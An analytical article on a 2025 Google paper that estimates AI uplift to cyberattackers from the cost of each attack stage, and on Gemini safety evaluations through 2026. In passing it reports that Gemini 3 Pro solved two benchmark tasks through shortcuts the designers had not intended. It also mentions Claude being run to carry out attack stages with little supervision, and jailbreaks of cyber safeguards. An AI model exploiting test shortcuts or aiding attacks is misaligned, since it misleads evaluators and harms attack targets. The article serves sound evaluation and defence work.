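How much money a model saves depends on what the task would cost without it, as well as on the model's solve rate. Suppose an expert who earns $250 an hour, about the rate in Google's survey, takes eight hours to do a task, which costs $2,000. A model solves the task in 20% of attempts, and each attempt costs $5 plus 15 minutes of the expert's time to set up and check. The average cost per solution is about $340, a saving of 83%. If the expert could do the task alone in one hour, for $250, using the model would cost more than working without it, even though its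 solve rate would still be 20%.

The main missing information is how long human experts take to complete the challenges. The April version lists "human expert baselines" among the parts of the benchmark, but its human estimates are for famous past attacks, which are of little help in estimating how long an expert would need for one of the 50 challenges. Google could collect this data by timing security specialists on the challenges, with and without the model.

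An overall score also needs weights. The paper describes weights based on how common each technique is in real attacks, but doesn't publish them. A simple count of solved tasks weights each skill by the number of tasks that test it. If the inferred counts are right, 31 of the 50 tasks test exploitation or operational security. But exploitation and the stages where evasion matters most, according to the paper, account for only about a fifth of an attack's cost in Google's survey. So a model could improve a lot on this test while saving attackers little, or the reverse.

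### Three uses for defenders

Rodriguez and colleagues propose three ways for defenders to use the results. The simplest is to look for gaps in their defences by matching a model's strengths to the stages of the attack chain, then checking whether they could detect or stop an attacker who had that help. Given the high score for operational security, for example, they would check whether they could spot a hidden program or disguised communication with an attacker's server. This would be worthwhile even if the score were misleading, because human attackers hide too. But the evidence is much too weak to justify taking money from other defences.

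The second use is to imitate AI-assisted attackers in exercises. A red team would start with a real group's known methods, then add AI at the stages where misuse reports and test results suggest it would help. The paper's example is APT42, an Iranian state-backed espionage group that deceives people at charities, news organisations, universities and similar targets to get into their networks. This seems the most practical proposal, since a red team can test assumptions about AI during the exercise, without a precise cost estimate. But none of the benchmark's listed techniques test the ability to deceive people, which APT42 depends on, so the red team would have to rely on misuse reports for that part of the attack.

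The third is to measure how much a defence raises the cost of an attack. Evaluators would test an AI-assisted attack with and without the defence and compare the costs. The defence could be a safeguard built into the model or a measure on the target's network. The paper describes this idea but does not report a trial of it.

For this purpose, evaluators would have to drop the rule that one success is enough to count a challenge as solved. Suppose a defence cuts a model's success rate from 20% of attempts to 5%. At $2 an attempt, the average cost per success rises from $10 to $40, which could make the attack unprofitable against low-value targets. But with 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from almost 100% to 72%, so the challenge would probably still count as solved and the score would not show the defence's effect.

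## Use in Gemini safety decisions and reception since 2025

Google turned the 2025 paper's method into one of the tests it runs on new Gemini models before release. A research paper can leave its overall score uncalculated, but a company has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to release a model.

### Capability levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's rules for Gemini safety decisions are in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and last updated in April 2026 as version 3.1. The rules center on critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google acts to reduce it. To set a CCL, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need.

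According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches the cyber level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it helps attackers so much with high-impact cyberattacks that Google would expect additional harm "at severe scale". No test can measure that directly, so cybersecurity experts review the results and judge whether a model has reached the level.

Google also sets alert thresholds, which are test results below a CCL that indicate a model may soon reach it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL as a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. Once a model passes the threshold, Google can't rely on that assumption and has to test more closely.

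If the experts can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, Google labels it accordingly and applies mitigations. It did this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think under the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although later analysis showed that the model had not reached it.

Google DeepMind also used the paper's cost estimates when it modelled how far Gemini 3 Pro could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. It had experts' estimates of what each stage of past attacks had cost, and it estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. Together, these figures are enough to calculate a total saving. Google used the estimates to interpret Gemini's test results and to judge how well its safeguards worked. This is the closest it has come to using the cost differential score. But the automation figures are forecasts about AI in general rather than measurements of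 Gemini, and Google's published results don't include an estimated saving for Gemini 3 Pro or the size of saving that would put a model at the CCL.

### Eleven hard tasks and no complete attacks

Google still uses the key skills benchmark, which covers reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. It has retired its other cyber evaluations because it considers this one much more informative.

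The benchmark's first set has 50 tasks, 12 of which are hard for an experienced professional. Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first to reach the cyber alert threshold. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the hard tasks.

Two of the 11 successes came through shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the records of those attempts and concluded that the shortcuts had made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly. Google therefore counted both, which was the cautious choice, since a strict count would have been nine. Reading the records also partly makes up for a weakness of the test, which is that a model can pass just by producing the flag.

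Only one hard task in the first set remained unsolved, so the set could hardly measure further improvement. Google had expected this and had commissioned a second set from the same outside company. Each of the second set's 13 challenges simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to research a network, break in, look around and then break in somewhere else. This set also covers all seven attack archetypes, while the techniques listed in the 2025 paper left out phishing and denial of service.

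Gemini 3 Pro didn't complete any of the 13. Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL, and released it with mitigations as a precaution.

Gemini 3 Pro probably failed all 13 challenges because most of them contained at least one stage it could almost never complete. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each attack had four stages and the model had an even chance of completing each one, it would complete an attack in about 6% of attempts. Google gave models at least ten attempts at each challenge, so the chance of failing all 13 would be about 1 in 4,000.

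In the paper's terms, that stage would be a bottleneck that AI had not yet removed, and defenders would benefit from knowing which stage it was. Google published only the total and said it hoped to give more details later.

The result is also weaker evidence about uplift than about what the model can do alone. The CCL concerns help to attackers, and an attacker who can do the one stage the model fails could leave the rest to the model. A model that did 90% of the work of every attack would still score zero on a count of completed attacks. To estimate how much time the model saves an attacker, Google would need to record how far each attempt got and how long a person would take to finish it.

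Outside testers supplied a little of this missing information. They found Gemini 3 Pro was quicker than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering and well-defined tool use, but had more trouble with hard tasks. Google's cybersecurity team considered these findings consistent with its own.

### Scores from different tests

Within about eight months, scores on the hard tasks rose from none (in the text of the paper's March version) or one (in the April version) for Gemini 2.0 Flash to six for Gemini 2.5 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the upward trend is surely real.

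Gemini 2.0 Flash was limited to 30 commands per attempt. The later harness prompted the model to review and adjust its plan, and allowed it to search the web as well as run commands and Python scripts. Google's tasks are unpublished, so web access probably helped less than in the *CTFusion* experiments, where agents copied published answers. A model could still look up how a tool works, and wrong syntax was one of Gemini 2.0 Flash's main problems.

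The number of attempts changed too, from an average of about 25 per challenge to between 10 and 200, depending on the model and the difficulty. A challenge counts as solved after one success, so extra attempts alone can raise a model's score.

Giving a model better tools and more attempts is sensible in a safety test, because real attackers will do the same. But part of the rise in scores since Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from better testing. Google could find out how much by running the old model in the new harness with the same number of attempts.

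### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

Google published less about the models that followed.

| Model | Hard separate tasks | End-to-end attacks | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 6 of 12 | No score | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | No score | No score | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
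| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | No score | No score | CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | No score | No score | CCL not reached |

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but didn't provide enough uplift to reach the CCL. Google also tested the model with Deep Think, a mode in which it does more computation before answering. After accounting for the cost of that computation, Google found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of computation, the model didn't appear more capable with Deep Think.

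This is the paper's economic reasoning applied to a real model. A plain solve rate wouldn't show the difference.

The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its frontier safety tests but given only a quick summary without details. The model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which explains the method but came out three months earlier and so can't contain the new model's scores. Mowshowitz's complaint is fair, particularly for cyber, where Google had found an improvement in a model already above the alert threshold.

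For the two Flash models, Google relied mainly on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both justify this by stating that the new model had no material increase in performance in the areas the safety framework covers. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hacking is different from writing software, but an end-to-end attack also requires persistence through a long technical task, so Google was right to run additional cyber tests on both models. Those are the scores outsiders would most like to see. Google also strengthened Gemini 3.6 Flash's safeguards against cyber misuse.

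### Gemini 4 Argon

Google changed its order of release with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google first gave the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through what it calls the Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Finding such flaws is part of the expensive work that the cost collapse argument is about, and early access gives defenders time to do it before attackers can use the same model.

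The press also reported that Argon solved 12 of 12 simulated attacks and that Google could not rule out that the model had reached the cyber CCL. Under the rules Google described for Gemini 3 Pro, "cannot rule out" is a formal designation that requires mitigation even though Google has not established that the model has reached the CCL.

The figure of 12 could refer to either set of challenges in the key skills benchmark. The first set has 12 hard challenges, but they are separate tasks and Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of them, so solving all 12 would add almost nothing to what Google knew about that model. The second set consists of simulated attacks, but it had 13 in November 2025, so Google must have removed or replaced at least one if the figure refers to this set. Going from solving none to solving all of them in under a year would be far more important than solving one more task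 in the first set.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses cyber threat models before assessing the CCL, as the framework's procedure suggests. If Google still bases those threat models on the cost estimates it used for Gemini 3 Pro, the Argon decision shares the estimates' weaknesses, including their reliance on a few famous attacks. The report also has separate sections on how well the cyber safeguards cover misuse and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Both matter much more when Google can no longer argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

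The later Gemini 4 Carbon soon outscored Argon on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with 54.8% to Argon's 42.0%, according to Google DeepMind. If Argon completed every attack in a test, Google needs a harder set of attacks to measure improvement in later models.

### Should defenders act where AI is strong or weak?

SecurityWeek interpreted the 2025 paper as advice to act where AI is weak. The paper puts more emphasis on the stages that AI makes cheaper. Google DeepMind's summary for general readers presents the framework as a way to identify necessary defences before attackers can exploit AI.

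SecurityWeek's reading has some logic, since a defender can stop an AI-assisted attack at any stage, including one where AI doesn't help the attacker. Adding costs at any stage can also offset what AI saves the attacker elsewhere. If AI saves an attacker $20,000 on writing malware, a defence that adds $20,000 to the cost of moving through the network cancels the saving.

AI's weaknesses may not last. Gemini went from solving half of the hard tasks to nearly all of them within one generation, while a company can take years to rebuild its network. Defenders would be wiser to choose measures that would remain hard to overcome even if AI improved at that stage of an attack, and to use test results mainly to decide which gaps are most urgent.

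### Influence on other evaluators

The paper's clearest direct influence is within Google. The Gemini 3 Pro report cites it as the motivation for its benchmark. Raluca Ada Popa, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google's public account of Argon's safety work. Outside the company, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the paper and includes the key skills benchmark in its survey of AI developers' tests. This suggests that people who monitor AI companies have noticed the method, but it doesn't show that other developers have adopted it.

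Much of the other guidance resembles the paper but doesn't clearly draw on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that threat models often use the attack chain and MITRE ATT&CK, but both are much older than the paper, so this is little evidence of its influence. The Forum's advice is closer to the paper's approach when it recommends that companies find the critical stages of an attack where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage, which may involve identifying bottlenecks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly advised evaluators in 2026 to name the bottleneck a model removes. The Forum is an industry body that Google helped to found, so its agreement is not independent support.

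The Forum improves on the paper in one respect by telling companies in its guidance to state their assumptions about the skills, tools and resources an attack requires and about who the attacker is, from novices to advanced groups. Google assumed a median Google expert throughout its cost survey. A company that repeated the survey for several kinds of attacker would learn which of them a model helps most.

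Evaluators have also moved towards longer attacks. UK AISI points out that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while real attacks require dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular released a new benchmark in June 2026 that includes gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. A simple explanation for the general trend is that models were solving the old tests, though Irregular may also have carried over some ideas from the paper, whose challenges it supplied under its old name.

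Axios also describes a benchmark that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure what a jailbreak leads to, rather than just whether one is possible. Lukošiūtė and Swanda similarly argue that assessments of cyber risk have to consider adoption and harm as well as capability. In September 2025, Google began to assess expected real-world harm more directly in version 3 of its safety framework. This answers part of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection, though Google may not have had it in mind. Google would still have to show how it uses the number of challenges a model solves to estimate expected harm.

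### The 2025 conclusion and attacks in 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mainly made attacks faster and larger in scale, and that the model they tested couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The conclusion about capabilities became outdated first. According to UK AISI, no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview later succeeded at them 73% of the time.

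Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Verizon found that attackers rarely use AI for uncommon techniques, which is consistent with AI mainly increasing the speed and scale of attacks. The zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI fits that view less well, because finding such flaws used to require skilled specialists. But we don't know whether those criminals could have managed without AI. Sperisen and colleagues' finding about novices is stronger evidence of a change because it shows capability uplift as the paper defines it.

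Autonomy makes it harder to distinguish added speed from added capability. The riskiest account in Anthropic's data belonged to someone whose software let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little direction. Each stage may have been familiar, but an attacker who no longer needs to supervise them can run many attacks at once or attempt one that would have required a team.

Most of the accounts Anthropic studied had asked for help with evading defences, but these requests do not show whether the attacks stayed hidden. An agent that tries one thing after another may be easy to notice. If defenders have a 5% chance of spotting each failed attempt, the chance that 100 failures all go unnoticed is only about 0.6%.

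The key skills benchmark gives a model that succeeds on its 200th attempt the same credit as one that succeeds on its first, although on a defended network the 199 failed attempts might have alerted the defenders. Google could correct for this by counting the alarms a model triggers as well as the flags it captures, and by ending the whole series of attempts once the simulated defenders had seen enough to respond.
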